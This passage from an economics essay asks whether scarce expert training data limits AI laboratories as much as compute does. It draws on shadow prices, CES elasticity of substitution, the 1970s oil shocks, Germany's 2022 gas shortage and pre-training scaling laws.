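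All of this assumes that laboratories know what data is worth to them. The Chinese buyers who train models with and without a dataset before paying for more are measuring that value, as the theory requires. A buyer who doesn't run such tests could be spending too much on data as easily as too little.

### What a shortage does to the share

The shadow price of an input is what one more unit would be worth to a buyer. It equals the market price when the buyer can get as much as it wants at that price, and is higher when the buyer can't.

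A hypothetical laboratory spends $5 million on data and $95 million on compute. It wants more data of the same quality and would pay four times the current price for an additional unit, but nobody can supply it. To find the elasticity, we value all its data at this shadow price, which makes data $20 million of a $115 million total, or about 17 per cent. With *r* equal to one, 10 per cent more data would add about 1.7 per cent to output, instead of the 0.5 per cent implied by data's share of actual spending.

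More generally, if the shadow price is *k* times the market price, the share becomes

s* = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

| Shadow price as a multiple of the market price | Data's share if it gets 5% of spending | Data's share if it gets 9% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 17% | 28% |
| 10 | 34% | 50% |

Compute can be scarce too, in which case what matters is how scarce data is relative to compute. A laboratory that would pay four times the price for more data and twice the price for more chips belongs in the row for 2. If it would pay the same multiple for both, the ordinary cost share is correct.

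If the laboratory in the example could move one dollar from compute to data, it would get data worth four dollars to it for a dollar's worth of compute. So it would offer experts more money, pay vendors in advance and hire people to check the work. Other laboratories would do the same, the price of data would rise towards its shadow price, and more of the budget would go to data. A gap this large can last only while there is an obstacle that money can't quickly remove. Laboratories that have money but still can't turn it into good data would therefore be evidence of such a gap, while high prices would not.

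### Is data harder to scale than compute?

When Greenblatt asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast how laboratories divide their spending, Patel agreed that it was "overwhelmingly compute" but added that compute is easier to scale up than data. This could mean that experts get more expensive as laboratories hire more of them. The price would then already reflect the difficulty, and the cost share would still be a fair measure of data's importance for any buyer too small to affect the price. Or it could mean that laboratories can't get more good data at any reasonable price, in which case the share understates data's importance. Patel's defence of expert data depends on the second reading, or at least on buyers being large enough to push up the price for themselves.

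Spending on data has grown quickly. Mercor expects its 2026 revenue to be about five times that of 2025, and its annualised revenue reached $2 billion despite a serious security breach in March, as Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure grew 4.3-fold between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Mercor's figure overstates the market's growth, since some of its customers came from Scale, and part of the increase could reflect higher pay rather than more work. Even so, if experts' time were nearly impossible to scale, a large recruiter's revenue would be unlikely to grow as fast as a leading laboratory's spending on compute.

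Laboratories left Scale readily in 2025, which also suggests that the company did not control a supply of experts that nobody else could reach.

Expert pay should rise if laboratories are competing for too few people. Project Mercury paid bankers $150 an hour, but one rate from one project can't show a trend. Still, if another hour of a banker's time had been worth $600 to OpenAI, doubling the rate would have been worthwhile, provided it brought in enough extra bankers. Since OpenAI paid $150, either it had about as many bankers as it wanted at that rate, or more bankers wouldn't have solved the problem that limited it. The market for people with rarer skills could be quite different.

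Vendors' margins don't suggest an extreme shortage either. For every $100 that Mercor pays its contractors, its customers pay about $150, and the difference has to cover Mercor's own staff and its use of AI models. A firm that controlled something irreplaceable could charge a good deal more. Vendors also face new competitors. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling RL environments, and more have appeared since. In October 2026 Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces for AI agents, and its backers include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). However, takeovers such as Mercor's purchase of Deeptune could eventually leave fewer sellers with more power over prices.

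One recent deal gives Patel's view some support. Constantin (2026) reports in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* that the data firm Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion within 12 months on companies' internal data for training agents, with financing from Citi and Hercules. This is ten times Micro1's annualised revenue in late 2025. The company is interested in "exceptions that require judgment", which a hired expert may find hard to invent. There would be less reason to borrow so much for records of real work if laboratories could get everything they needed by paying experts to write tasks. But the deal also shows a vendor turning borrowed money into training data on a large scale.

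Chinese buyers blacklist vendors whose work is poor, which they would not do if they were desperate for any data. This fits a shortage of good data better than a shortage of data in general. If much of what vendors offer is bad, the ability to tell good data from bad becomes valuable, and a laboratory can't buy that ability by the hour as it buys a banker's time.

### The price of Mechanize

Patel's main market evidence was a single deal, Google's reported purchase of Mechanize for close to $2 billion. Dina (2026), *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, draws on the same Business Insider reporting but gives a lower figure, more than $1.5 billion, and describes the talks as ongoing. Three former Epoch AI researchers launched Mechanize, which makes environments for coding, in April 2025. Earlier in 2026 it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, and Patel was one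 of its investors.

Google wanted to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 employees and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, rather than buy the whole company. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that the deal was complete by September but does not give a final price. Co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved there too. They work mainly on mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive.

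At Project Mercury's rate, $1.5 billion would pay for ten million hours of expert work. If Google paid about that much for a dozen or so engineers and a licence, it must have thought that knowing how to build environments was scarcer than the expert time needed to fill them with tasks. This is awkward for both sides. Patel can say that environments are expert data, so Google paid a fortune for expert data, but Greenblatt can reply that environments have improved mainly because developers learned which ones they want, and that Google was paying for this kind of knowledge.

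Other deals suggest that the price had a lot to do with coding. In a similar deal in July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion for a licence from Windsurf and to hire its chief executive and several researchers, according to eWeek's *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight*. Windsurf sold a coding product, not training environments. Google paid only about $100 million for a licence and more than 20 researchers from Contextual AI, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). That is less than $5 million per person, while the reported Mechanize price is more than $40 million for each of its 35 employees, most of whom may not have moved. Both of the expensive deals offered Google a way to catch up in AI coding, where some of its recent models had done badly.

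The licence under discussion was non-exclusive, which also suggests that Google did not mainly want the environments. If it had, it would probably have paid to keep them from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is only weak evidence, because hiring people and licensing technology also lets a large company avoid the antitrust review that a full takeover would bring, and an exclusive licence might have attracted regulators' attention.

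Greenblatt replied that, judged by spending, compute and staff matter far more. If Google divides its budget well, the last dollar it spends on data adds as much as the last dollar it spends on compute, so a small percentage change in either input matters in proportion to how much Google spends on it. OpenAI forecast spending up to $19 billion on training compute in 2026, more than 12 times the reported Mechanize price, and a laboratory has to pay for compute again every year. Much of the Mechanize money arguably counts as spending on hiring rather than data.

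The reply works only if laboratories can get the data they want at the market price, and Patel's remark about scaling casts doubt on that. But the shortage would have to be severe to reverse the conclusion. For data to matter as much as compute at the margin, its shadow price would have to be about 19 times its market price if data gets 5 per cent of spending, or 10 times if it gets 9 per cent. Nothing in the pay, margins or growth of the data market suggests so large a gap. A factor of two or three seems possible for the best material, which depends heavily on scarce researchers and careful checking. With a 9 per cent cost share, that would put data's true share at roughly 17 to 23 per cent, so losing a tenth of the data would reduce a laboratory's output by about 2 per cent.

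## How a small complementary input can limit output

A laboratory can use an input's cost share to estimate how a small change in that input would affect output. But the dispute over expert data concerns large changes. Greenblatt imagined removing three quarters of the data, and compute may grow tenfold within a year or two. The effect of changes that large also depends on how well a laboratory can make up for missing data with more compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

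### Fixed recipes and flexible ones

Suppose a baker's recipe needs 10 grams of dried yeast for every kilogram of flour, and the baker can't change the ratio. Half the yeast then makes half the bread, and extra flour without extra yeast makes no more bread. However expensive yeast becomes, the baker still buys 10 grams per kilogram of flour, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is zero.

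Most recipes allow some substitution. When yeast is expensive, for example, a baker can use less and let the dough rise overnight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent and output stays the same. Knoblach and Stöckl (2019), in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*, credit this definition to Joan Robinson, who published it in 1933. John Hicks had proposed an equivalent measure a year earlier, while studying how the supply of an input affects its owners' income.

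If σ is one, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of yeast makes the baker use 1 per cent less of it relative to the other ingredients, so yeast keeps the same share of spending. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case. If σ is very large, the inputs are almost perfect substitutes, like the same grade of flour from two mills, and the baker buys nearly all the flour from whichever mill is slightly cheaper. Inputs are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

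Suppose a laboratory spends 5 per cent of its budget on data, the price of data doubles relative to that of compute, and the laboratory can still buy as much data as it wants. Under the cost-share formula used in *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2025), data's share of spending would rise to 9.5 per cent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is zero and to 6.9 per cent if σ is 0.5. It would stay at 5 per cent if σ is one and fall to 2.6 per cent if σ is two. Buyers therefore spend a larger share of their budget on a complement when it gets more expensive.

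### Two large changes

Until the 1960s, economists mostly assumed that σ was one, because labour and capital seemed to earn stable shares of national income. The shares were less stable within individual industries. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published a more flexible formula, whose history Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, reconstructs from archives. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". For compute K and data D, the formula is

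Y = [(1 − s)K^ρ + sD^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

We can think of output, Y, as effective compute. We measure both inputs, K and D, relative to their starting amounts, so K, D and Y all begin at 1. If a laboratory has chosen its inputs well, *s* is then data's starting cost share. Doubling both inputs always doubles output. When σ is one, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Y = K^(1−s) × D^s.

Greenblatt's claim was that this cut in data, to D = 0.25, would not make a huge difference. If *s* is 5 per cent and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

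Y = 1 / (0.95 + 0.05/0.25) = 1 / 1.15 = 0.87

which is a loss of 13 per cent. We can also keep the data as it is and raise compute tenfold. With the same σ, output is 1 / (0.95/10 + 0.05), or 6.9 times the start.

| σ | Output after data falls to a quarter | Output after compute rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% lower | 9.3 times the start |
| 1 | 7% lower | 8.9 times the start |
| 0.5 | 13% lower | 6.9 times the start |
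| 0.2 | 48% lower | 2.1 times the start |

Data's cost share is 5 per cent in every row. A laboratory whose effective compute triples every year needs about three weeks of growth to make up a 7 per cent loss, about six and a half weeks to make up 13 per cent, and seven months to make up 48 per cent. Greenblatt's claim therefore looks right if σ is one or more and defensible at 0.5, but it fails at 0.2.

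Hulten's theorem corresponds to the row for σ = 1. Baqaee and Farhi point out that its weights stay constant after a large change only in a Cobb-Douglas economy, and they derive a second-order formula to correct the theorem for other economies.

With complements, cutting data also lowers output by more than a proportional increase raises it. At σ = 0.5, cutting data to a quarter lowers output by 13 per cent, while quadrupling it raises output by 4 per cent. At σ = 0.2, the loss is 48 per cent and the gain is about 1 per cent. A laboratory could therefore find that a large batch of new expert tasks barely helps, and still be badly hurt if it lost most of the tasks it already has.

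### The ceiling

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so K^ρ shrinks towards zero as compute grows. In the limit only the data term is left:

Y → (sD^ρ)^(1/ρ) = s^(1/ρ) × D

With data fixed at 1, output cannot exceed s^(1/ρ), however much compute the laboratory buys. At σ = 0.5, this limit is 1/0.05, or 20 times the starting output. At σ = 0.2, it is only about 2.1 times, and a tenfold increase in compute brings output almost to the limit. Another tenfold increase would add less than 0.1 per cent.

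The ceiling is proportional to D, so doubling the data doubles the ceiling. If compute grows tenfold and data doubles, output at σ = 0.2 rises to 4.2 times its starting level, compared with 2.1 times if data stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, doubling the data matters less, raising output from 6.9 to 8.3 times its starting level.

A small starting share does leave more room for growth. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same formula to estimate how much faster AI research could go with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed amount of compute. It gives compute a weight of one half, so at σ = 0.5 the ceiling is only twice the starting speed. For an input with a starting share of 5 per cent, the ceiling is 20 times the starting level, and if data starts at 9 per cent, it is 11 times.

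But the ceiling is far more sensitive to σ than to the share. At σ = 0.8, with data starting at 5 per cent, the ceiling is 160,000 times the starting output. Data still limits what compute can do, but no laboratory would notice the limit for many years. The case for a bottleneck therefore requires that σ be well below one, not just that data and compute be complements.

### How shares move when inputs grow unequally

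As compute grows and data doesn't, each piece of data becomes more valuable. If we value both inputs at their shadow prices, data's share is

sD^ρ / [(1 − s)K^ρ + sD^ρ]

At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in compute raises data's share of the combined value of data and compute from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. A unit of data becomes worth 100 times as much relative to a unit of compute. Because there is ten times as much compute, the total value of data rises only tenfold relative to that of compute, from 5:95 to 50:95. One per cent more data would then add about 0.34 per cent to output, compared with 0.05 per cent at the start.

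The laboratory's accounts might show the opposite. Suppose it began with $5 million of data and $95 million of compute, then bought ten times as much compute at the same price. If its experts charge the same as before and it can't find more of them, it spends $5 million on data and $950 million on compute. Data's share of actual spending falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, while its share at shadow prices rises to 34 per cent. A falling cost share could therefore mean either that compute is replacing data easily or that the laboratory badly wants data it can't get.

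A small share of spending today therefore doesn't rule out a bottleneck later. If the amount of data stays fixed and σ = 0.5, 1 per cent more data raises output as much as 1 per cent more compute once compute has grown 19-fold. At σ = 0.2 compute only has to double, and at σ = 0.8 it has to grow about 130,000-fold. If a laboratory's research compute grew 4.3-fold every year, as Anthropic's whole bill for compute and infrastructure recently did, it would reach these points in about six months at σ = 0.2, two years at σ = 0.5 and eight years at σ = 0.8. But spending on data seems to have grown at roughly the same rate as compute, so a laboratory's mix of the two may have changed much less than the tenfold example suggests.

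In any short period, output growth is the average of the growth rates of compute and data, weighted by their shares at shadow prices. If the two inputs are complements, the slower-growing one gains weight over time, and in the long run output grows only as fast as that input. If they are substitutes, the faster-growing one gains weight and eventually determines output growth. At σ = 1 the weights stay constant, so if data starts with a 5 per cent share, its weight stays at 5 per cent.

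Whole economies show the same pattern. Sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a rising share of sales, a process known as Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that these shifts reduced total American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points, which slowed growth noticeably over those 66 years but came nowhere near stopping it.

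### More time makes substitution easier

The baker with a fixed recipe can't use less yeast today but can look for another recipe by next month. Knoblach and Stöckl describe a model by the economist Charles Jones built on this idea. Each technique is a recipe that allows little or no substitution, but a firm can choose among all the recipes it knows. Under particular assumptions about how good the recipes are, a firm that chooses freely behaves in the long run as if σ were one, even if σ is zero for each recipe. Some related models assume that a firm has a wide choice before it builds a factory and almost none afterwards.

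Energy is also a small input. In *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019) fitted a production function to American data on fossil fuel, labour and capital since 1949. Fossil energy's share of output began at around 3 per cent and then rose and fell closely with its price, as one would expect if businesses can hardly reduce their fuel use when the price rises. The estimated short-run elasticity of substitution (σ) was close to zero.

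Energy-saving technology hardly improved for decades, then began to improve quickly after the oil-price rises of the 1970s. Hassler and colleagues project that fossil energy's share will settle a little below 10 per cent if this kind of innovation continues. Without it, the share would head towards 100 per cent, as the CES formula predicts for a scarce complement. But when energy-saving technology advanced faster, technology for saving labour and capital advanced more slowly, presumably because the two compete for the same research effort.

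A laboratory is in a similar position. This month it has a fixed set of tasks and graders, and with more chips it can do little except run more attempts at those tasks or train a larger model on them. Over a year, its researchers might find ways for models to learn more from each task or to write tasks themselves, though this would leave less time for work that saves compute. This is one way to understand Greenblatt's emphasis on research into processes, since a shortage of expert data gives laboratories a reason to look for methods that need less of it.

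Forethought argues that AI researchers could switch to new methods in days or weeks instead of years. Even if they can, the benefit depends on how fast they switch relative to the growth of compute. American businesses had decades to adapt to expensive oil while their other inputs grew by a few per cent a year. A laboratory whose compute grows tenfold in 19 months has to find new methods much faster to get the same benefit, so the short-run σ could matter for longer than the energy case suggests.

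### Which producer, and which input?

σ also depends on how broadly one defines the producer. Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared American factories in places with different wages. Within a single factory, σ between capital and labour was about 0.3 to 0.5. For manufacturing as a whole it was 0.5 to 0.7, because when wages rise, factories that rely on machines can undercut those that rely on workers and take some of their customers. In the simplest version of their model,

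σ for the industry = (1 − χ) × σ within a factory + χ × ε

where ε measures how readily customers switch between factories' products. The number χ is zero if all factories use the same mix of capital and labour, and one if some use only capital and the rest only labour.

Something similar can happen inside a laboratory. If experts become expensive, the laboratory can shift effort from merger models, which need bankers to write rubrics, to skills such as programming, where tests can check many of the answers. σ is then higher for the laboratory's overall progress than for any one skill, but the shift doesn't help people who need merger models.

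Defining the *input* more broadly has the opposite effect. *How Does Data Aggregation Impact Elasticity of Substitution Estimation?* (Schrammel and Schreiber, 2023) estimates how readily American importers switch between suppliers of the same product when trade costs change. The median σ fell from 6.0 with very narrow product categories to 4.5 with the broadest ones. A steel pipe of a given width from China is a close substitute for the same pipe from South Korea, but "tubes, pipes and hollow profiles" covers many things that can't replace one another. Baqaee and Farhi also note that firms within a sector tend to be substitutes, while whole sectors tend to be complements.

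The laboratories' quick departure from Scale shows that one vendor's data can replace another's, but not that compute can replace expert data. The elasticity of substitution (σ) is probably much lower between compute and expert data than between vendors.

Estimates of σ from elsewhere in economics may be a poor guide to its value for data and compute. Knoblach and Stöckl collected 852 estimates for capital and labour in the American economy, most of them between zero and somewhat above one, and report that recent evidence favours 0.4 to 0.7. A value in that range would make data a moderately strong complement to compute, but there is no particular reason to think the two behave like capital and labour. Forethought also warns that such estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of the inputs varied only about twofold, and that nobody has tested the CES formula over changes of several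 orders of magnitude. A tenfold rise in compute with fixed data is already well outside that twofold range.

### When a little data is essential

The CES formula cannot represent an input that is easy to replace at today's quantities but indispensable when only a few per cent of that quantity is left. This limitation matters for Patel's comparison with oil. If σ is one or less, output is zero without data. If σ is above one, the laboratory can produce output without any data, and at σ = 2 losing all of it would reduce output by only about 10 per cent.

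Some training data seems to limit a model's performance even when it is a small share of the total. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size and replaced more and more of the human-made examples with synthetic ones. On almost every dataset, performance fell only slightly until about 90 per cent of the examples were synthetic, and then dropped considerably. In further tests, models trained on 2.5 per cent human data did reliably better at fact-checking and question answering than models trained on none. Most of these tests used 5,000 examples, of which 2.5 per cent is 125. The tasks are simpler than the ones bankers and physicians write for frontier laboratories, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

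In this experiment, σ between human and synthetic data is high when human data is plentiful and low when almost none is left. An estimate of σ from replacing the first 90 per cent of the human data would therefore suggest that human data is dispensable, while an estimate from the last 10 per cent would suggest that it is a severe bottleneck. Patel's oil example concerns the case where almost none of the input is left, but Greenblatt's cut leaves much more.

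The implications for growth depend on whether models need a minimum number of human examples or a minimum proportion. If 125 examples are enough for a dataset of any size, a laboratory that has them can add synthetic data indefinitely. If human examples must make up 2.5 per cent of the total, a laboratory with 5,000 of them can expand the dataset 40-fold, to 200,000 examples. Beyond that, each doubling of the dataset requires twice as many human examples. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities because it kept the size of each dataset fixed.

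## What oil and gas shocks show about small inputs

Nobody has measured how well compute can replace expert data when the amounts used change a lot. Patel's comparison with oil helps because whole economies have suddenly had to use less oil or natural gas, which are also small inputs. In each case, economists could compare the fall in output with the fall implied by the input's share of spending.

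### Electricity and Walmart

Hulten's theorem values a small shock at the producer's Domar weight. In the final version of their paper (2019), Baqaee and Farhi work out what to add when the shock is large. Suppose the productivity of electricity producers falls by 20 per cent in many small steps. The theorem applies to every step, but with the weight that electricity has by then. If electricity takes a growing share of spending as it becomes scarce, each step does more harm than the one before. The term that Hulten's theorem leaves out therefore depends on how the weight changes:

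d² log Y / d(log A)² = dλ / d log A

Here Y is total output, A is the producer's productivity and λ is its Domar weight.

Walmart and the American electricity industry start with similar shares of sales, but Baqaee writes in EconomicDynamics that after a bad shock, electricity's share would soar and Walmart's would fall, perhaps rapidly. This is because shoppers can go to another store, while households and factories would keep buying electricity at much higher prices.

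If we know the weight before and after the shock, we can use the average of the two:

change in log Y ≈ ½ × (λ before + λ after) × change in log A

Suppose electricity and Walmart each suffer a 20 per cent shock. Both start with a weight of 4 per cent, so Hulten's theorem implies a loss of 0.8 per cent of output for each. If electricity's weight rises to 12 per cent, the average of its starting and final weights is 8 per cent and the loss is 1.6 per cent. If Walmart's weight falls to 2 per cent, its average is 3 per cent and the loss is 0.6 per cent.

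In Baqaee and Farhi's model of the American economy, a small shock to construction does more harm than a small shock to oil and gas, which is a smaller industry, but a very large shock does more harm if it hits oil and gas. Nearly every industry uses oil, and extraction buys relatively little from other industries, so the economy can't easily shift resources into producing more of it.

Most industries seem to have trouble replacing their inputs. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2026) estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between inputs for 174 American industries. The average is 0.49, and 86 per cent of the industries have an elasticity below one.

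### The oil shocks of the 1970s

In 1973 the oil exporters' cartel OPEC drove up the price of crude oil, which rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974. The price peaked at $37 in 1980, after the Iranian revolution, further restrictions in 1979 and Iraq's invasion of Iran. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979.

To estimate the size of the shock, Baqaee and Farhi compare the growth of oil production from 1973 to 1980 with its long-run average. By the end of the period, production was about 13 per cent below that trend. Hulten's theorem then puts the loss of world output at

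1.8% × 13% = 0.23%

while the average of the two weights gives

½ × (1.8% + 7.6%) × 13% = 0.61%

They acknowledge that one could dispute the 13 per cent, but the second result is about 2.6 times the first whatever the size of the shock.

The rise in oil's share also shows how hard oil was to replace. In the CES formula, a rise from 1.8 to 7.6 per cent after a 13 per cent shortfall implies a σ of about 0.08. That is close to a fixed recipe, though a truly fixed one would have cut output by the full 13 per cent.

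The recessions that followed were deeper than 0.61 per cent in some countries. American GDP, for example, fell by 2.5 per cent after the first shock. Baqaee and Farhi's calculation leaves out changes in employment and investment. They expect that including these would make the loss larger.

### Germany without Russian gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia. Less than two weeks later, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists, including Baqaee, published a forecast of what a sudden stop in those imports would cost. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compares the forecast with what happened. Moll and Schularick had helped write the forecast, so they were partly judging their own work.

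Gas accounted for about 1 per cent of German spending. In the simplest version of the argument, the economy loses 20 per cent of its gas but keeps using all its other inputs as before.

| σ between gas and other inputs | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.2% |

Because gas starts from such a small share of spending, even very limited substitution prevents most of the loss. The forecast used a model of 30 industries in 40 countries, in which a shortage could spread along supply chains. The largest loss in the model was 2.3 per cent of national spending. Bachmann and colleagues published a range of 1 to 3 per cent, which left some room for effects outside the model.

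Studies funded by business associations and trade unions predicted a far larger loss, of between 6 and 12 per cent or slightly more. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF warned of Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. Industry feared that a lack of gas would stop the production of glass, and therefore of bottles, then medicines, and so on. Moll and colleagues think managers were often right that a particular process could not run without gas. But their customers could still import the same product.

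Russia sharply reduced the flow through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. Between July and the following March, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of its usual consumption. Additional imports, mainly Norwegian gas and liquefied gas brought by ship, replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Consumption fell by 20 per cent, which covered the rest and let Germany put more gas into storage. German GDP grew by 1.9 per cent in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

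Some of the changes took only weeks or months:

- Industry used 26 per cent less gas. BASF made much less ammonia at its main German site and brought it in from plants abroad, including its own in the United States. Some glassmakers switched their furnaces to fuel oil.
- Households used 17 per cent less. They began saving in March 2022, before higher wholesale prices had reached their bills.
- New import terminals took longer. The first opened in mid-December and, together with those that followed, supplied only about 3 per cent of usual consumption that winter.
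- Power stations hardly helped. In August, members of Bachmann's group had described a path in which they would use 45 per cent less gas, but the actual saving was 2 per cent. Many French nuclear reactors were out of service, and a drought had reduced hydroelectric power.

Production in energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20 per cent, but the rest of industry declined only slightly, so the shortage did not spread along supply chains as many had feared it would. In a comment on the paper, the economist Tarek Hassan found consistent evidence in earnings calls by 190 German companies. Even at the peak, gas supply accounted for only about 2 per cent of the risks they mentioned, compared with nearly 8 per cent for inflation.

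Gas's share of German spending rose from about 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. With a 20 per cent fall in consumption, this implies a σ of roughly 0.14. If σ had been 0.05, the share would have risen to about 41 per cent. Using the average of the two weights, and 22 per cent for the size of the shock because the formula uses logarithms, the loss comes to

½ × (1% + 4%) × 22% = 0.6%

The 4 per cent is a monthly peak, while the fall in consumption is a nine-month average, so comparing them probably somewhat overstates how hard gas was to replace.

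### Objections to the optimistic reading

Germany lost its largest gas supplier but still used four-fifths as much gas as before, so its experience doesn't show what happens to an economy with no gas.

The economist James Hamilton, in another comment on Moll and colleagues, objects that the simple calculation assumes the economy keeps using all its labour and capital. Workers and machines stand idle in a recession, so the calculation rules one out. Hamilton argues that in past oil shocks, drivers paid more for petrol and bought fewer cars, and carmakers could not quickly find other work for their factories. Moll and colleagues accept that leaving out such effects was probably the biggest gap in the forecast. Hamilton agrees that the effects were limited in Germany, where people could turn down the heating without spending less on other things.

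GDP also leaves out some of the cost to households. A country that pays more for imported gas becomes poorer even if it produces as much as before. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since 1950, although gas was only one cause of that year's inflation.

Luck seems to have mattered less. Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13 per cent of the gas saved in 2022 to mild weather. They also calculate that if Russian supplies had stopped on 1 April, German storage would still have been about a quarter full at the end of the winter.

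### The oil shock of 2026

The war between the United States and Iran provided another test when it disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging* (2026) describes the resulting oil-market shock as the largest in history. According to The Nation (Thailand), the bank estimates that world oil supply initially fell by about 10 million barrels a day, which is roughly a tenth of the total.

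In *The Harm from Hormuz*, Krugman argued that a large disruption to oil supply would almost inevitably cause a global recession, because people have few quick ways to use less oil. In earlier crises, a significant part of the fall in oil use came from lower economic output. A fall in the use of an input therefore does not by itself show that producers have found substitutes.

Formal estimates varied widely. The Dallas Fed estimated that losing close to 20 per cent of world oil supply for one quarter would reduce global growth in that quarter by 2.9 percentage points at an annual rate, or about 0.7 per cent of the quarter's output. According to the Miami Herald, Goldman Sachs calculated that world GDP would fall by 27 per cent if producers could make no substitutions. The bank described this as a ceiling and did not expect it to happen. When it ignored inputs worth less than 0.01 per cent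 of gross output, the loss dropped to 10 per cent. Most of the 27 per cent therefore came from assuming that producers could not manage without even these very small inputs.

The shock had barely slowed global growth after six months, mainly because demand adjusted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations* (2026). The damage could still grow. Hodges (2026), in *Aramco CEO warns of 2% GDP growth, >6% inflation*, reports that the disruption had lasted nearly eight months by late October and that the head of Saudi Aramco was warning of 2 per cent growth and inflation above 6 per cent if it continued.

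### From oil to expert data

Patel is right that a small share of spending can understate an input's importance. In the 1970s, oil's share understated its importance by a factor of 2.6, and losing all oil would surely be ruinous. But the cuts economies have faced were partial, and they did much less damage than they would have if production required inputs in fixed proportions. This supports Greenblatt's view that a laboratory could lose some of its expert data without great harm.

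The German gas shock does not show that a laboratory could lose most of its expert-labelled data without a large fall in output. Suppose data takes 5 per cent of a laboratory's spending and is as hard to replace as gas was in Germany, with a σ of 0.14. In the CES formula, losing a fifth of the data reduces output by about 2 per cent, but losing three quarters, as in Greenblatt's example, reduces it by about 59 per cent. Greenblatt can be right only if data is considerably easier to replace than gas was.

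The shares of oil and gas roughly quadrupled when they became scarce. Data's share of laboratory spending shows no sign of a comparable rise, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a doubling. The lack of a clear rise is weaker evidence against scarcity for data than it would be for oil, because anyone willing to pay the market price in the 1970s could generally get oil, whereas laboratories can't spend more on experts if there are none to hire.

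Germany got most of its relief by buying gas from other sellers. Laboratories similarly left Scale for its competitors, but switching vendors would not help if experts were scarce at all of them. BASF switched to ammonia from abroad, much as MiniMax queried Claude to copy its skills. But copying helps laboratories that are catching up more than it helps the leader, which has fewer skills to copy from others.

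The comparison with oil also fails because burning oil destroys it, while a laboratory can train on the same data again. Suppose a laboratory buys $1 million, $2 million and $4 million of tasks in successive years, and each task is useful for three years. If it buys $8 million in the fourth year, it will have $14 million of useful tasks, compared with $10 million if it buys only $4 million. Halving that year's purchases therefore reduces its stock of useful tasks by only 29 per cent. Even if it buys nothing, it still has $6 million of tasks from the previous two years, which gives it time to look for other methods.

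However, a laboratory's compute grows much faster than an economy's other inputs do during an oil shock. If compute grows 4.3-fold in a year, as Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure recently did, and the amount of usable data stays the same, data per unit of compute falls by 77 per cent. Oil production in the 1970s fell only 13 per cent below its trend, and German gas use fell by 20 per cent. If the supply of expert data stopped growing for long, the imbalance could be much larger than in either of those shocks.

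## What pre-training shows about data limits

Economists had to use prices and output after a shock to infer how hard oil and gas were to replace. In pre-training, researchers can measure the trade-off between inputs directly. They have trained hundreds of models with different amounts of text and numbers of parameters (also called weights). But these experiments use mostly web text, not expert data.

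### A scaling law for parameters and text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They recorded each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The other five numbers, E, A, B, α and β, come from the fit. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. Their sum is the reducible loss.

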